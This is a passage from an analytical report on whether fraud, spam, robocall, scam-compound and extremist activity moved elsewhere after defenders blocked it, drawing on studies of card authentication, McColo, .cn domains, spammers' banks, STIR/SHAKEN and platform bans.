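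The EBA and ECB also suggest that criminals target payments exempted from authentication. They note that most types of remote card payment made without authentication had fraud rates above the average for all card payments, 3.3 cents per €100 in 2024. But that average includes payments in shops, where fraud is rare. The average for remote card payments alone was 9.1 cents, and the rates for unauthenticated types ranged from about 1 cent to 17 cents. Criminals may well be seeking out exemptions, but this comparison doesn't show that they are.

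In Britain, criminals get past authentication by persuading customers to reveal the one-time passcodes that banks send. They then use the passcodes to make a purchase or add the card to a digital wallet. UK Finance credits the passcodes with reducing the average loss per remote fraud case, which fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025. The number of cases more than doubled over the same period, so total losses barely changed. Customers almost always get this money back, but more of them now have to report a fraud and replace a card.

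### Customers who make the payment themselves

A criminal who can persuade the customer to send the money doesn't need to defeat the bank's authentication. British banks call this authorised push payment fraud. The victim may be paying for goods that don't exist or investing in a fictitious fund. Some groups run these scams from compounds staffed by trafficking victims. British losses from authorised push payment fraud rose by 19 per cent in 2025 to £576.4 million, just below their 2021 peak, while losses from unauthorised fraud fell by 5 per cent to £703.4 million.

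In the EEA, fraudulent bank transfers rose by 24 per cent in 2024 to €2.5 billion. The share in which the criminal had manipulated the payer rose from 65 to 74 per cent. Manipulation therefore cost over €500 million more than the year before, while other transfer fraud fell slightly. Announcing the findings, the EBA (2025) concluded that authentication remains effective against the fraud it was designed to stop, but that stopping manipulation will require new defences.

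Some card criminals have probably changed their method, although the British totals give only weak support for this. Authorised and unauthorised losses moved in opposite directions in 2021 and 2025, but both fell in 2022 and 2023, and both rose in 2024.

In some authorised fraud, the victim means to pay a real solicitor or supplier, but the criminal supplies different account details. Banks can often catch this by checking whether the name matches the account. Such scams made up more than half of authorised losses in 2020 and just under a quarter in 2025. Name checks do not help when the victim pays the person they meant to pay, and losses from those scams rose by 35 per cent in 2025, or about £113 million, to £437 million. Losses from redirected payments fell by only about £21 million that year, so displacement could explain less than a fifth of the rise, unless the checks also prevented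 a large increase in redirected payments. Some of the rise also comes from older fraud, because victims of investment scams can take years to realise what has happened.

Even a little displacement from cards to these scams would matter, because each scam does so much more harm than a card fraud. An investment scam cost an average of about £14,900 in 2025, and victims got back 48 per cent of the money lost. If one in every 110 or so prevented remote card frauds led to an investment scam instead, criminals would take as much money as before, and victims would bear far more of the loss. Across the EEA, customers bore about 85 per cent of losses from bank transfer fraud in 2024, compared with 38 per cent for cards. Since October 2024, Britain has required banks to reimburse victims of many authorised scams. This shifts the loss to banks but, as UK Finance points out, criminals still keep the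 money.

### How much of the prevented fraud moved

King reports the Federal Reserve's figures for all American cards, which allow a rough estimate for the first year after the liability deadline. The last two columns below apply the 2015 fraud rates to the spending that the 2016 figures imply.

| Payments | Fraud per $100, 2015 | Fraud per $100, 2016 | Fraud in 2016 | At the 2015 rate | Difference |
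|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 12.2 cents | 9.3 cents | $2.9 billion | $3.8 billion | −$0.9 billion |
| Remote | 15.5 cents | 18.7 cents | $4.6 billion | $3.8 billion | +$0.8 billion |

Calculated from unrounded figures, the extra remote fraud equals about 87 per cent of the in-person fraud prevented. This assumes that the remote fraud rate would have stayed constant without chips, but Hayashi's debit-card figures show it rising by about 1.3 cents a year before chips were introduced. If remote fraud on all cards was following that trend, the estimate falls to about 50 per cent. Both estimates cover a single year, when many shops had yet to install chip readers, and neither has a comparison group. Hayashi's later figures, which cover only debit cards, show no surge in remote fraud.

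For Europe between 2015 and 2019, the same kind of adjustment leaves no extra remote fraud to count as displaced, although better online security may have hidden some. More fraud probably moved to remote payments in the countries that adopted chips in the 2000s, since they had done less to protect those payments, but the later British and French figures aren't enough to work out how much. The evidence therefore supports the view that some fraud was displaced, possibly half or more of the prevented fraud in one American year, but it doesn't establish a reliable rate for any country.

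## Spam: what happened when domains, hosts and banks were cut off

A business that sells unlicensed pills or fake watches by spam needs a way to send email, a website, a domain name, goods to ship and a bank to take card payments. Between 2008 and 2012, defenders cut spammers off from web hosts, cheap domain names and banks, and researchers measured the effects. Spammers replaced hosts and domain names so easily that the volume of spam soon recovered or never fell. Bank accounts were harder to replace, and losing them seems to have put some sellers out of business.

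### What a spam business needs

Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, traced one order from start to finish. On 27 October 2010, the Grum botnet, a network of infected computers that criminals controlled remotely, sent an email advertising Viagra. The link used a domain name registered nine days earlier through a Russian company and led to a website hosted in Brazil. The payment page was hosted in Turkey, and the money went to a bank in Azerbaijan. Ten days later, the order arrived from Chennai, India.

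The spammer usually handles only the advertising. An affiliate programme runs the shop, arranges payment and delivery, and pays the spammer a commission, typically 30 to 50 per cent of the sale. Many spammers can work for one programme and several programmes can use one bank, so there are fewer programmes than spammers, and fewer banks than programmes.

Levchenko and colleagues collected nearly a billion spam links between August and October 2010 and identified 45 programmes selling pills, replicas or software. They attempted 120 purchases and used the 76 that were authorised to find out which banks handled the money.

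| Resource | Concentration | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Domain names | One Russian registrar sold almost 40% of the domains | Often under $1 each in bulk, within minutes |
| Web hosting | The largest host had just over 10% of the web servers | From $30 a month |
| Goods | 13 suppliers, with no clear bottleneck | Probably easy to find |
| Card payments | Three banks served over 95% of the goods, weighted by volume of spam | Days or weeks, plus fees and the risk of losing money the bank holds |

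The 95 per cent figure applies only to the three kinds of goods, which accounted for 38 per cent of the links. It measures how much spam advertised the goods, not how many people bought them.

A large market share doesn't make a supplier a choke point. The Russian registrar had almost 40 per cent of the domains, but about 900 other companies could sell a spammer a new one. Levchenko and colleagues treat the damage from losing a resource as the price of replacing it plus the income lost in the meantime, and both were tiny for a domain name.

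### McColo: four months to recover

Late on 11 November 2008, the two networks that connected the Californian hosting company McColo to the internet cut it off, after The Washington Post showed them what its customers were doing. Clayton (2009) explains in *How much did shutting down McColo help?* that the machines controlling six major botnets were at McColo, so infected computers around the world stopped receiving instructions.

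Google's *2008* (2009), a review of the year's spam, put the fall in spam at 70 per cent. *Another one bytes the dust*, from Spamhaus, which compiles blocklists of spam sources, put it at about 60 per cent and noted other reports ranging from 5 to 90 per cent. Much of the difference was probably due to where people measured. Blocklists were already stopping most botnet spam before delivery, so anyone who counted only the spam that got past them saw a smaller change.

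Clayton examined email at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers and found that the spam easiest to block had fallen most. Messages to addresses that didn't exist dropped from as many as 900,000 a day to about 50,000. The improvement recipients noticed was therefore probably smaller than the drop in the headline figures.

Spam began rising again after two weeks and took four months to recover, according to *Spam levels recover* (Martin, 2009). Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) dated the recovery to the second half of March, but the security company MessageLabs, cited by eWeek, put it in February. If volume fell by 70 per cent and recovered steadily over four months, the shutdown prevented about six weeks' worth of spam.

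Web hosting is cheap, but recovery took four months because the spammers had lost control of a large number of infected computers, which were much harder to replace than server space. Those computers had instructions to contact McColo's addresses. McColo found another connection within days, and the botnets sent spam again for a few hours until that network cut it off too. Spamhaus expected the spammers to have to infect many more machines with software that contacted other addresses.

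The recovery may therefore have harmed people whose computers were newly infected. Google recorded nine times as many emails carrying viruses in March 2009 as in February, which fits that explanation, though the number had been far higher the previous summer.

Spammers also seem to have learned from the shutdown. Google suggested that they were building sturdier botnets, or running them below capacity to avoid drawing attention to a new host. Later shutdowns reduced spam for much less time. Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) reports that spam recovered less than a month after the host 3FN went offline in 2009, and two days after another host, Real Host, did.

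Defenders then targeted the botnets themselves. Several major ones lost most or all of their capacity in late 2009 and early 2010, but spam volume in the first quarter of 2010 was only 12 per cent lower than in the previous quarter and was 6 per cent higher than a year earlier. Google concluded that spammers who lost one botnet bought, rented or built another.

### Chinese domain names: a move to Russia

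For much of 2007 and 2008, a domain name ending in China's .cn cost one yuan, or 10 to 15 US cents, and buyers needed few documents. On 11 December 2009 the Chinese registry announced that it would require paper documents, and began enforcing the rule three days later. The lowest reported price rose to about $10.

Liu, Levchenko and colleagues (2011), in *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*, tracked the domains in spam from mid-November 2009 to mid-March 2010, using three collections of spam, a blacklist and the registration dates of 1,000 sampled domains. Spammers stopped registering .cn names almost immediately. They had rarely used Russia's .ru before, but from mid-January they were registering as many .ru names as they once had .cn names. New spam domains under .com, .net and .org stayed roughly level, so a general increase in spam domains doesn't explain the rise in .ru names.

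The domains used in spam took longer to change. Spammers kept using their stock of .cn names for six weeks, then switched to .ru within a single week in late January. The total volume of spam did not change, which makes this about as close to complete displacement as real cases come. Spammers lose almost nothing by using a different country's domain, since few customers are likely to care how the address ends. A researcher in December would have been misled by looking at either measure alone, because new registrations made the rule look like a complete success and the domains in spam made it look like a failure.

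Some spammers may also have switched to free web-hosting services. Softpedia's *Drop in CN Spam after NIC Changes Registration Policy* reports that links to these services became 25 per cent more common in spam between 14 and 17 December.

Even without a drop in total spam, some people may have benefited. Spamhaus (2009) noted that many networks outside China had begun blocking any email with a .cn link, which must have affected legitimate Chinese businesses too. Those businesses may have gained when the spammers left, although new buyers of .cn names faced higher prices and more paperwork. Owners of Russian domains may have ended up with the bad reputation instead.

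A more selective measure had a clearer effect on individual domains but did little to the business as a whole. In September 2010, eNom, a large American registrar, agreed to act on reports from LegitScript, a company that checks online pharmacies. Liu and colleagues followed 1,223 pharmacy domains that spammers had registered through eNom. By late January 2011, eNom had suspended 825 of them, and owners had transferred another 151 to other registrars. One affiliate programme accounted for 100 of those transfers, all within three days.

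Those transfers are direct evidence of displacement, because the same names appear at both registrars. They probably understate it, since a spammer who loses a name can buy a new one elsewhere. Most of the suspensions came on 22 December, at least seven weeks after the domains appeared in the spam the researchers collected. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that one botnet's domains were in use for less than six days on average, so spammers may already have finished with many of these names. Even at $10 each, replacing all 825 would have cost only about $8,000. eNom also had only 9 per cent of the pharmacy domains in the study.

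### Banks: a resource that takes weeks to replace

To take card payments, an affiliate programme needs a bank that will accept a risky business and complete its checks. Levchenko and colleagues couldn't find even an intermediary that would open an account in less than five days. Banks also commonly hold back 10 per cent of a risky seller's income for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines, and a seller whose account closes can lose all the money held back.

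Suppose a programme takes $10,000 a day through one bank (these figures are invented). Losing a domain name costs it a few dollars and perhaps some minutes of sales. If the bank closes its account and it can't take payments for five days, it loses $50,000 in sales, and the bank may keep up to another $180,000 that it has held back.

Levchenko and colleagues kept placing orders for four months after their study. Many programmes changed banks in that time, but only one bank was new to the researchers, which suggests that few other banks would take the programmes' business.

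Brand owners soon began to exploit this by buying counterfeit goods from the sites and complaining to Visa or Mastercard, which could identify the seller's bank and fine it if it kept the account open. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) studied the results using 429 successful orders from 40 affiliate programmes over two years and records of about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the seller stopped using the account within 30 days of a complaint.

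The researchers then checked what happened to their next order from the same programme. For comparison, the figures include accounts that fell out of use without a complaint.

| Next order | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mainly forced programmes to change banks, and the share that stopped taking orders was hardly any higher. Here too, much of the business moved. But unlike a change of domain name, each change of bank could cost a programme weeks of sales and, in many cases, over $1 million in withheld funds.

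Sellers of counterfeit software were hit hardest. A large software maker complained about every programme it could find and pursued each new account the programmes opened. No further order succeeded on six of the 16 accounts that drew complaints, compared with eight of the 44 that did not. Those numbers are too small to be conclusive, but messages between the sellers are consistent with them. In late November 2011 a programme called OEMPay told its affiliates that it was closing while it looked for a new bank, and a forum member wrote that all the software programmes had closed. Complaints against pharmacies were less comprehensive, and the pharmacies had more money and experience to help them recover.

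McCoy and colleagues credit the campaign with devastating card sales of counterfeit software. However, some of the disruption occurred because a Latvian bank that several of the programmes used was caught up in a banking crisis the same month. Some orders may also have failed only because sellers had become better at recognising researchers.

The sellers who survived found several ways round the complaints:

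- Two software programmes stopped selling the complaining company's products and kept selling counterfeits of other companies' software. Only a brand's owner could complain about it, so the harm moved to companies that hadn't.
- Some pharmacies replaced Viagra and other brands with unbranded versions, although fewer customers recognised the names.
- Sellers disguised their payments. In 2010 about 10 per cent of pharmacy payments carried the wrong business category, but by the last two months of the study it was close to 70 per cent. One software programme put its payments through a Spanish car-rental agency.
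- Some programmes demanded identity documents to keep out test buyers. This drove away real customers too, and one affiliate reported that only about 10 per cent of orders were being completed.

Some sellers tried PayPal or Bitcoin, apparently without success. Banks were a choke point partly because customers wanted to pay by card. At one large online pharmacy, card payments had brought in over 95 per cent of revenue.

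A choke point is also most useful when defenders can block it faster than attackers can replace it. Levchenko and colleagues argued that defenders could use a few test purchases to identify a seller's new bank sooner than the seller could open another account. They proposed that American banks refuse certain card payments to banks on a regularly updated list. Spammers had the advantage with domain names, because they could register a new one within minutes.

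This evidence doesn't show that closing accounts reduced spam overall, because McCoy and colleagues tracked the shops rather than the spammers who advertised them. When OEMPay closed, it asked its affiliates to take their traffic away, and a spammer with a working botnet could have advertised something else. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) had warned that closing the three banks would not end spam, because spammers had recovered from serious setbacks before.

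### Robocalls: signed and unsigned networks

Telephone spam offers a more recent test. Scammers in the United States often make automated calls that display a false number, and since 2021 the country has been introducing a system called STIR/SHAKEN to stop this. The phone company where a call starts adds a digital signature, which the receiving company can check. The signature includes one of three levels of assurance, called attestation levels. Level A means the company knows the customer and has confirmed their right to use the number. Level B means it knows the customer but hasn't confirmed that right, and level C means it is only passing on a call from elsewhere. The signature helps companies decide which calls to trust and trace bad ones to their source, but it doesn't block calls.

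Protection is very uneven. In 2025, 85 per cent of calls between the largest American carriers carried a signature, compared with 17.5 per cent of calls between smaller ones, according to TNS (2026), a company that sells services to phone carriers. Smaller carriers have been slower to replace older equipment, and signatures are generally lost when a call passes through a network that isn't based on internet technology.

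TNS (2025) also reported that bad actors were targeting weaknesses in the smaller carriers' networks. That may well be true, but the signing figures measure only a difference in protection, not a move from large carriers to small ones. Early figures don't suggest that many calls had left the large carriers either, since unwanted robocalls from their numbers fell by only 2 per cent in 2023 (TNS, 2024).

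Monthly data from TransNexus, which sells robocall-prevention software, provide some evidence of a change among signed calls. *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* (2025) reported a sharp rise in robocalls with level B attestation, and *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from February 2026* (2026) reported another increase. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), robocalls were mostly level across the three attestation categories. Robocallers may have looked for companies that would sign calls without checking the number, but companies may also have started labelling the same calls more accurately. These figures cover only signed calls, so they would miss a move to older networks where signatures disappear.

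Some callers have found ways to get a trusted signature instead of avoiding the system. TNS gives the example of SIM boxes, which hold many SIM cards and make bulk calls look like calls from ordinary mobile phones. The company warns that this has made even level A attestation less reliable. Callers can change their method in this way without leaving the better-protected carriers.

Whether scammers turned to text messages is harder still to judge. STIR/SHAKEN authenticates calls, not texts, so its statistics can't answer the question.

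Americans still receive billions of illegal robocalls a month, according to Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database*. In May the FCC, the US communications regulator, adopted a proposal, *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), that would cut off providers that enable illegal calls and raise the standards for attestation. Phillips (2026) reports in *Fed up with robocalls?* that the FCC also voted in November to bar several Chinese telecoms companies from direct access to American phone numbers.

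Both measures treat access to the phone network as a choke point. Whether it is one depends on how many phone companies will knowingly carry illegal calls, and how quickly a caller who loses one can find another. The total number of providers suggests that it may not be, since TransNexus's customers received signed calls from 1,557 other companies in February 2026. But there were thousands of banks in 2010 too, and only a few would handle payments for spammers.

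## Scam compounds: raids, relocation and new groups of victims

Many of the scams in which victims send the money themselves come from scam compounds, guarded sites mostly in Southeast Asia where large teams defraud strangers online. Governments have raided hundreds of suspected sites, and some operators have moved their equipment and staff to another country. But the industry was growing quickly and had already spread to dozens of countries, so many of the newer sites might have opened without the raids. There is better evidence that operators switched victims, turning to foreigners when China began to punish scams against its own citizens.

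### What a compound needs

According to *Cyber Scamming Goes Global*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, most compounds have a Chinese-speaking landlord who maintains the site and rents space to criminal groups. The best-known fraud is "pig butchering", named after fattening a pig for slaughter. A worker befriends someone on social media or a dating app, spends weeks or months gaining their trust, then persuades them to put money into a fake investment.

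The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress on the risks of the relationship with China. Its report *China's Exploitation of Scam Centers in Southeast Asia* (2025) cites an estimate that such scams brought in $63.9 billion worldwide in 2023. Compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos took about $43.8 billion, or about 40 per cent of the three countries' combined official GDP.

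Many of the workers are victims too. Recruiters lure them with false job offers, and guards beat those who miss their quotas or try to escape. The UN human rights office estimates that at least 300,000 people from 66 countries have been forced to do this work, according to JURIST's *UN calls human trafficking for cyber-scam operations a ‘wicked problem’*.

A site with armed guards and thousands of workers is hard to hide, so its owners need officials or armed groups to leave it alone. Compounds at Shwe Kokko, on Myanmar's border with Thailand, provide about $192 million a year to the militia that controls the area, and the militia passes half to the military government. In Laos, the state owns 20 per cent of a special economic zone where tens of thousands of people run scams. New Lines Institute (2026) argues that the light regulation meant to attract investors to such zones also suits criminals.

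An operator therefore chooses both where to work and whom to defraud. The choice of location depends mainly on the authorities near the compound, and the choice of victims depends mainly on how well their own police and banks protect them. Enforcement can change either choice without affecting the other.

### From online casinos to Cambodia, and out again

Chinese criminal groups ran illegal casinos and online gambling before they ran scams. After China began an anti-corruption campaign in 2012, many moved their gambling businesses to the Philippines, Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, beyond the reach of Chinese police. China continued to act against online gambling, and the groups took up scams as another source of income. Reports of pig butchering first appeared in China in 2018.

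The pandemic then ended much of the remaining casino business. China called many of its citizens home, and the casinos lost customers and staff. Their owners turned empty hotels and casinos into scam compounds and trafficked people from other countries to work in them. The gambling crackdown was only one cause of this apparent displacement from gambling to fraud.

Later crackdowns moved compounds over shorter distances. When Chinese police acted against sites on Myanmar's border with China, many relocated to the Thai border. Thailand tried to cut off their internet access in 2024, and some compounds installed satellite connections. That same year, the Philippines banned its offshore gambling companies, some of which were fronts for scams. The commission credits the country with significant progress since then, although some local officials still protected the criminals.

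Cambodia's crackdown began in July 2025. By 20 August 2026 the authorities had investigated 793 suspected sites, raided 624 of them, detained nearly 30,000 suspects and deported 58,266 foreigners, according to ABC News' *Cambodia claims it has wiped out online scam compounds* (2026). The government then announced that no compounds remained.

Amnesty International had reached a very different conclusion in June. The Straits Times' *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown, report says* (2026) reports that Amnesty identified 86 compounds operating in April, up from 53 a year earlier. The government had intervened at only 24 of them, according to AsiaOne's *Amnesty says Cambodia scam centres still operating despite crackdowns* (2026). However, the number of sites is a poor measure of how much scamming goes on, because Amnesty saw signs that compounds were splitting into smaller operations,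 some in residential areas. This could raise the count even if fewer people were working in them. Blue Dragon, a charity that helps trafficking victims, told the Associated Press that calls for help had fallen drastically but not stopped.

### Relocation or growth?

In April 2025, before the Cambodian crackdown, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) published *Inflection Point*, a report on the industry's spread. UNODC's announcement, carried by Scoop as *Cyberfraud in the Mekong reaches inflection point, UNODC reveals* (2025), describes compounds that moved because of police pressure, as well as related operations in Africa, South Asia, the Middle East and some Pacific islands. But Benedikt Hofmann, UNODC's regional representative, said the industry was expanding globally both through "natural expansion as the industry grows" and to protect against future disruption in Southeast Asia,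 so only some of the new sites replaced old ones.

The industry was certainly growing. UNODC estimated that victims in East and Southeast Asia lost between $18 billion and $37 billion in 2023 (Fortune, 2024). Its 2025 estimate, which also covers Australia and New Zealand, was $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion. RTHK's *Online scam losses at least tripled to US$114b in 2025* (2026) calls this at least a tripling, which is true of the upper estimates. Even the lowest figure for 2025 is 2.4 times the highest for 2023. An industry growing that fast would probably have opened new sites even without raids.

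Sites abroad were not new either. By 2017 the Chinese government said it had found scam operations in at least 40 countries, according to Humanity Research Consultancy's *The Scam Compounds Brief Special Issue* (2026). Most documented sites outside Southeast Asia, old and new, are outposts each run by a single leadership team, rather than compounds with a landlord and many tenants. Several countries had cases before the pandemic but no publicly reported ones after 2020. The consultancy suggests that groups may have tried these countries and left those with stronger policing, or may still be there undetected.

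To show that a scam compound relocated, investigators would need evidence that the new site opened after the old one closed and that the two shared owners, staff, equipment or money-laundering accounts. *Cambodia’s Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry’s Global Spread* (Le, 2026) describes three cases with some evidence of this kind. The table adds a Nigerian case from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Protecting Americans from China-Linked Scam Centers* (2026) and a Peruvian one from JURIST's *INTERPOL report reveals trafficking-based cyber fraud spread to Latin America* (2023).

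| Place | Evidence | Does it show relocation? |
|---|---|---|
| Thanh Hoa, Vietnam | A group rented a hotel from June 2026 and brought its equipment and data from Cambodia | Yes, according to the indictment |
| Sri Lanka | Police arrested over 1,000 foreigners in the first months of 2026 | Probably, though more active policing would also raise arrests |
| Madagascar | Chinese bosses hired Ugandans who had come home from Southeast Asian compounds | Workers moved, but the bosses may have been expanding |
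| Lagos, Nigeria | Officials arrested 148 Chinese nationals in December 2024 | Not from Cambodia's crackdown, which began seven months later |
| Peru | By December 2023, recruiters had lured 40 Malaysians there to run scams | Expansion is at least as likely |

Some new sites may have no connection with the old ones. INTERPOL attributes the spread partly to groups linked to Asia and partly to local groups using similar methods, though its figures can't separate the two. INTERPOL (2025) found that traffickers had taken 74 per cent of the workers it knew of to Southeast Asia, but that figure combines five years of notices, so it doesn't show whether the share was falling.

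The Vietnamese cases also suggest that operations change when they move. Most of the scammers who went to Vietnam run small teams, and the anti-scam investigator Ngo Minh Hieu told Le that they had used what they learned in Cambodia to start their own. They can buy scripts, stolen data and money-laundering services through the messaging app Telegram, and Hieu estimates that a 15-person operation costs less than $4,000 to set up. A team that size fits in a hotel or a few apartments, so it depends less on a complicit government than a compound does.

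Cambodia's crackdown left many people with scam experience looking for work. More than 210,000 foreigners linked to scams had left the country by March 2026, according to Cambodian figures in Humanity Research Consultancy's *The Scam Compounds Brief* (2026). The arrests in Sri Lanka equal about 0.5 per cent of that number, but nobody knows how many of the others found similar work without being caught. Thousands more were stranded in Cambodia without money or papers, and some considered going back to scamming. Mark Taylor, a consultant who used to work on trafficking there, told Le that the authorities had arrested forced workers while leaving most bosses alone. If he is right, the raids further harmed trafficked workers and left their employers free to recruit again.

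### The turn to foreign victims

The operations that China had identified by 2017 mainly defrauded Chinese speakers. In the first eight months of 2019, people in China lost more than $500 million to pig butchering. By 2024 Americans were losing at least $5 billion a year to such scams, and the US Treasury later estimated their losses to all scams based in Southeast Asia at $10 billion.

The commission traces the change to two events in 2021. In March, China's Ministry of Public Security released a video in which young men arrested for fraud in Myanmar chanted "Chinese don't scam Chinese". A few months later, the country's highest court stated that defrauding people in China from abroad was a crime, but appeared to leave out fraud against foreigners. According to the commission, Chinese groups in Southeast Asia began switching to foreign victims almost immediately, and some adopted the chant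 as a motto. The court made clear in July 2024 that scams against foreigners were also illegal, but foreign victims almost never report to Chinese police, so prosecutors have little evidence.

The dates alone don't prove that Chinese enforcement caused the switch, because the groups were also replacing Chinese workers with trafficked people from other countries during the pandemic, and foreigners in rich countries had more money to steal. Changes in recruitment are stronger evidence. After later crackdowns led by China, groups at Shwe Kokko began looking for English speakers to defraud Americans and Europeans. Since 2024, compounds in Laos have recruited large numbers of Indians for the same purpose.

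Scammers who returned to China provide another test. China prosecuted about 78,000 people for online fraud in 2024, and many of those convicted of minor roles serve only months or a few years. After their release, some open small operations in Chinese cities and target only foreigners, which Chinese speakers call "foreigner butchering". The commission counts at least 40 such court cases. In one, four men in Jiangxi province had defrauded only Japanese men. Chinese police can easily reach these operators, so their choice of victims explains their low risk better than their location does.

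The hotel group in Thanh Hoa made a similar calculation when it avoided Vietnamese victims and staff. It still targeted people in China, along with Taiwan, Japan, South Korea, India and the United States, so not every group has stopped targeting Chinese victims.

The national totals fit this account but don't show how much harm moved. In 2024, reported losses to online scams fell by 30 per cent in China and rose by about 40 per cent in the United States. The American rise in pig-butchering losses was roughly $1.5 billion, but calculating a displacement rate would also require the dollar value of the Chinese fall and an estimate of how much American losses would have grown anyway. Both countries' figures also depend on what victims report.

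Switching to foreign victims used to require workers who could write convincingly in the victims' language. Translation software and AI chatbots have reduced that need. A Kenyan man trafficked into KK Park, a large compound in Myanmar, said he had posed as a Texan cattle rancher and used ChatGPT to supply local expressions and answer detailed questions. OpenAI has banned some scam networks from ChatGPT. UNODC warns that AI lets one scammer defraud as many people as a whole team once could.

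Scam compounds were already turning to foreign victims in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so AI didn't start the shift. Compounds kept recruiting English speakers afterwards, and recruiters still advertise for "real models" to appear on video calls. AI has probably made targeting foreigners cheaper and more widespread. As the tools improve, scammers may be able to reach people whose languages few of their workers speak, including in countries where banks and police have little experience of these scams.

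### Where losses fell

Some countries have recorded lower losses since the recent crackdowns. In Singapore, scam losses fell 17.9 per cent to S$410.6 million in the first half of 2026, and cases fell 14.4 per cent, according to Xinhua's *Singapore scam, cybercrime cases fall 17.9 pct in H1* (2026). Scam and cybercrime cases had been falling there since 2025.

South Korea had a much larger fall. Lee (2026), in *정부 '초국가범죄' 대응 1년* for the news site Newsway, reported that losses to voice phishing, in which callers often pose as officials or bank staff, fell by 57.5 per cent in the first nine months of 2026, and that cases halved. A joint South Korean and Cambodian police team detained 289 suspects over about a year, according to The Korea Herald's *Joint team of S. Korean, Cambodian police apprehends 289 scam suspects* (2026).

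Those arrests are unlikely to explain all of the fall. South Korea also introduced a system for suspending suspicious accounts, and banks were already catching more fraud. The Korea Times' *Voice phishing cases detected by major banks double in 2025* (2026) reports that five large banks confirmed 8,760 fraudulent transactions in 2025, up from 4,343. If better protection in South Korea caused most of the fall, some of the scammers may now be calling people in other countries instead.

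Only a total of losses across countries could rule this out. UNODC estimated far higher losses for 2025 than for 2023, but 2025 included only the first six months of Cambodia's crackdown. It is therefore too early to say whether the crackdown has reduced losses overall.

### Joint enforcement

International bodies have mostly responded by calling for countries to act together. Interpol said in 2023 that "only concerted global action" could deal with the spread of scam centres. In *Inflection Point*, UNODC recommended that governments share financial intelligence and work together to trace and recover criminals' money. The UN human rights office wants countries to combine crackdowns with coordinated protection for trafficked workers.

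Joint police operations have so far been small compared with the industry. The UN crime research institute UNICRI (2026) lists an Interpol operation in Africa that led to 651 arrests and recovered $4.3 million. Asset seizures can be much larger. In October 2025 the United States seized about $15 billion in Bitcoin from the Prince Group, which it accuses of running compounds across Cambodia. That is nearly a quarter of the industry's estimated revenue for 2023, although the group may have accumulated it over many years.

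Money laundering may also be closer to a choke point than buildings, because many small teams now buy laundering services from the same online sellers. As with the spammers' banks, this depends on how quickly the teams can find another supplier.

Cooperation can also leave out some victims. In December 2025 China offered rewards for help catching 100 people wanted for scams "targeting Chinese citizens". Its police have taken large numbers of computers and phones from compounds they helped to raid abroad. The devices probably contain details of victims in many countries. Jason Tower, an expert on the compounds, told the commission that China had been unwilling to share that information with other governments.

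## Extremist groups: where they went after platform bans

An extremist group that wants followers needs an audience, unlike a scammer, who can make money from one victim at a time, and the sites with the fewest rules tend to have few visitors. Some extremist communities have therefore lost many of their members and newcomers when large platforms banned them, even when the most committed members regrouped elsewhere. But when Parler, a small and permissive platform, went offline, its users turned to similar sites, and their overall use of such sites did not measurably fall.

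### Choosing between tolerance and audience

The broadest evidence comes from *Safe Havens for Hate* (2025), a book by Tamar Mitts of Columbia University. She followed 114 militant and hate organisations across 67 platforms and wrote case studies of the Islamic State, the Taliban, the Proud Boys and QAnon. She measured each platform's strictness by counting the kinds of content its written rules prohibited.

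In *Whack-a-Mole No More*, a review of the book, Olaizola Rosenblat (2025) explains the main result, which is that groups looked for platforms tolerant enough to leave their material up and large enough to spread it, rather than simply gathering where moderation was weakest. A simple model of this choice multiplies the number of people a group could reach by the share of its posts that stay up. The figures here are invented.

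| Platform | People within reach | Violent posts that survive | Audience for violent posts | Mild posts that survive | Audience for mild posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and strict | 1,000,000 | 2% | 20,000 | 90% | 900,000 |
| Medium and tolerant | 100,000 | 60% | 60,000 | 95% | 95,000 |
| Small, with no rules | 5,000 | 100% | 5,000 | 100% | 5,000 |

An extremist group does best by posting violent material on a medium-sized platform and mild material on a large one. Mitts described this split to Wang (2025), in *How Extremist Groups Navigate the Online Ecosystem*. Groups organise on smaller platforms with weaker enforcement, but keep using Facebook, X or YouTube to reach the public with more innocuous posts. For example, the conspiracy movement QAnon spread its message on Twitter under the harmless-sounding hashtag #SaveTheChildren. So a safeguard can push some of a group's activity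 to another platform, while the group rewords what it still posts on the original one.

The Islamic State's move from Twitter to Telegram in the mid-2010s shows that a platform's value to an extremist group depends on more than the size of its audience. Twitter had given the group a huge potential audience, but it began suspending supporters' accounts in large numbers, and supporters had to rebuild their following with each new account. Telegram, which has public channels as well as private chats, had fewer users but looser moderation. It also offered encryption and privacy, which are useful for recruiting and planning. Olaizola Rosenblat notes that Mitts discusses these features in the case study but equates a platform's value with audience size in her broader conclusions.

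Moving to Telegram also made the group harder for strangers to find by chance. On Twitter, they could come across its posts through other people's posts. According to Telegram's *User guidance for the EU Digital Services Act*, the platform still does not use algorithms to promote trending content, and its search finds only channels that match what the user typed.

Olaizola Rosenblat argues that counting written rules is a weak way to measure moderation, because some companies have elaborate policies that they quietly ignore. This could exaggerate Mitts's main result. If a large platform has strict rules but rarely enforces them, a group that uses it will seem to be tolerating moderation to reach the audience, when it actually faces very little. Olaizola Rosenblat also points to Telegram and to X under Elon Musk, which both combine a large audience with light moderation, so groups there don't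 have to trade one for the other. Mitts's book also leaves out WhatsApp and gaming platforms, so it may miss some places groups moved to.

Mitts also followed some individual Twitter users to Gab, a less regulated network. *Platform Convergence and the Limits of Technical Solutions to Counter Online Hate* (Stabile, 2025) reports her finding that after Twitter suspended these users, they became significantly more likely to post hateful content and to engage with posts from the Oath Keepers, an American militia. The suspension may have caused this, but people who are already becoming more extreme are also more likely to get suspended.

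### Closing forums on Reddit

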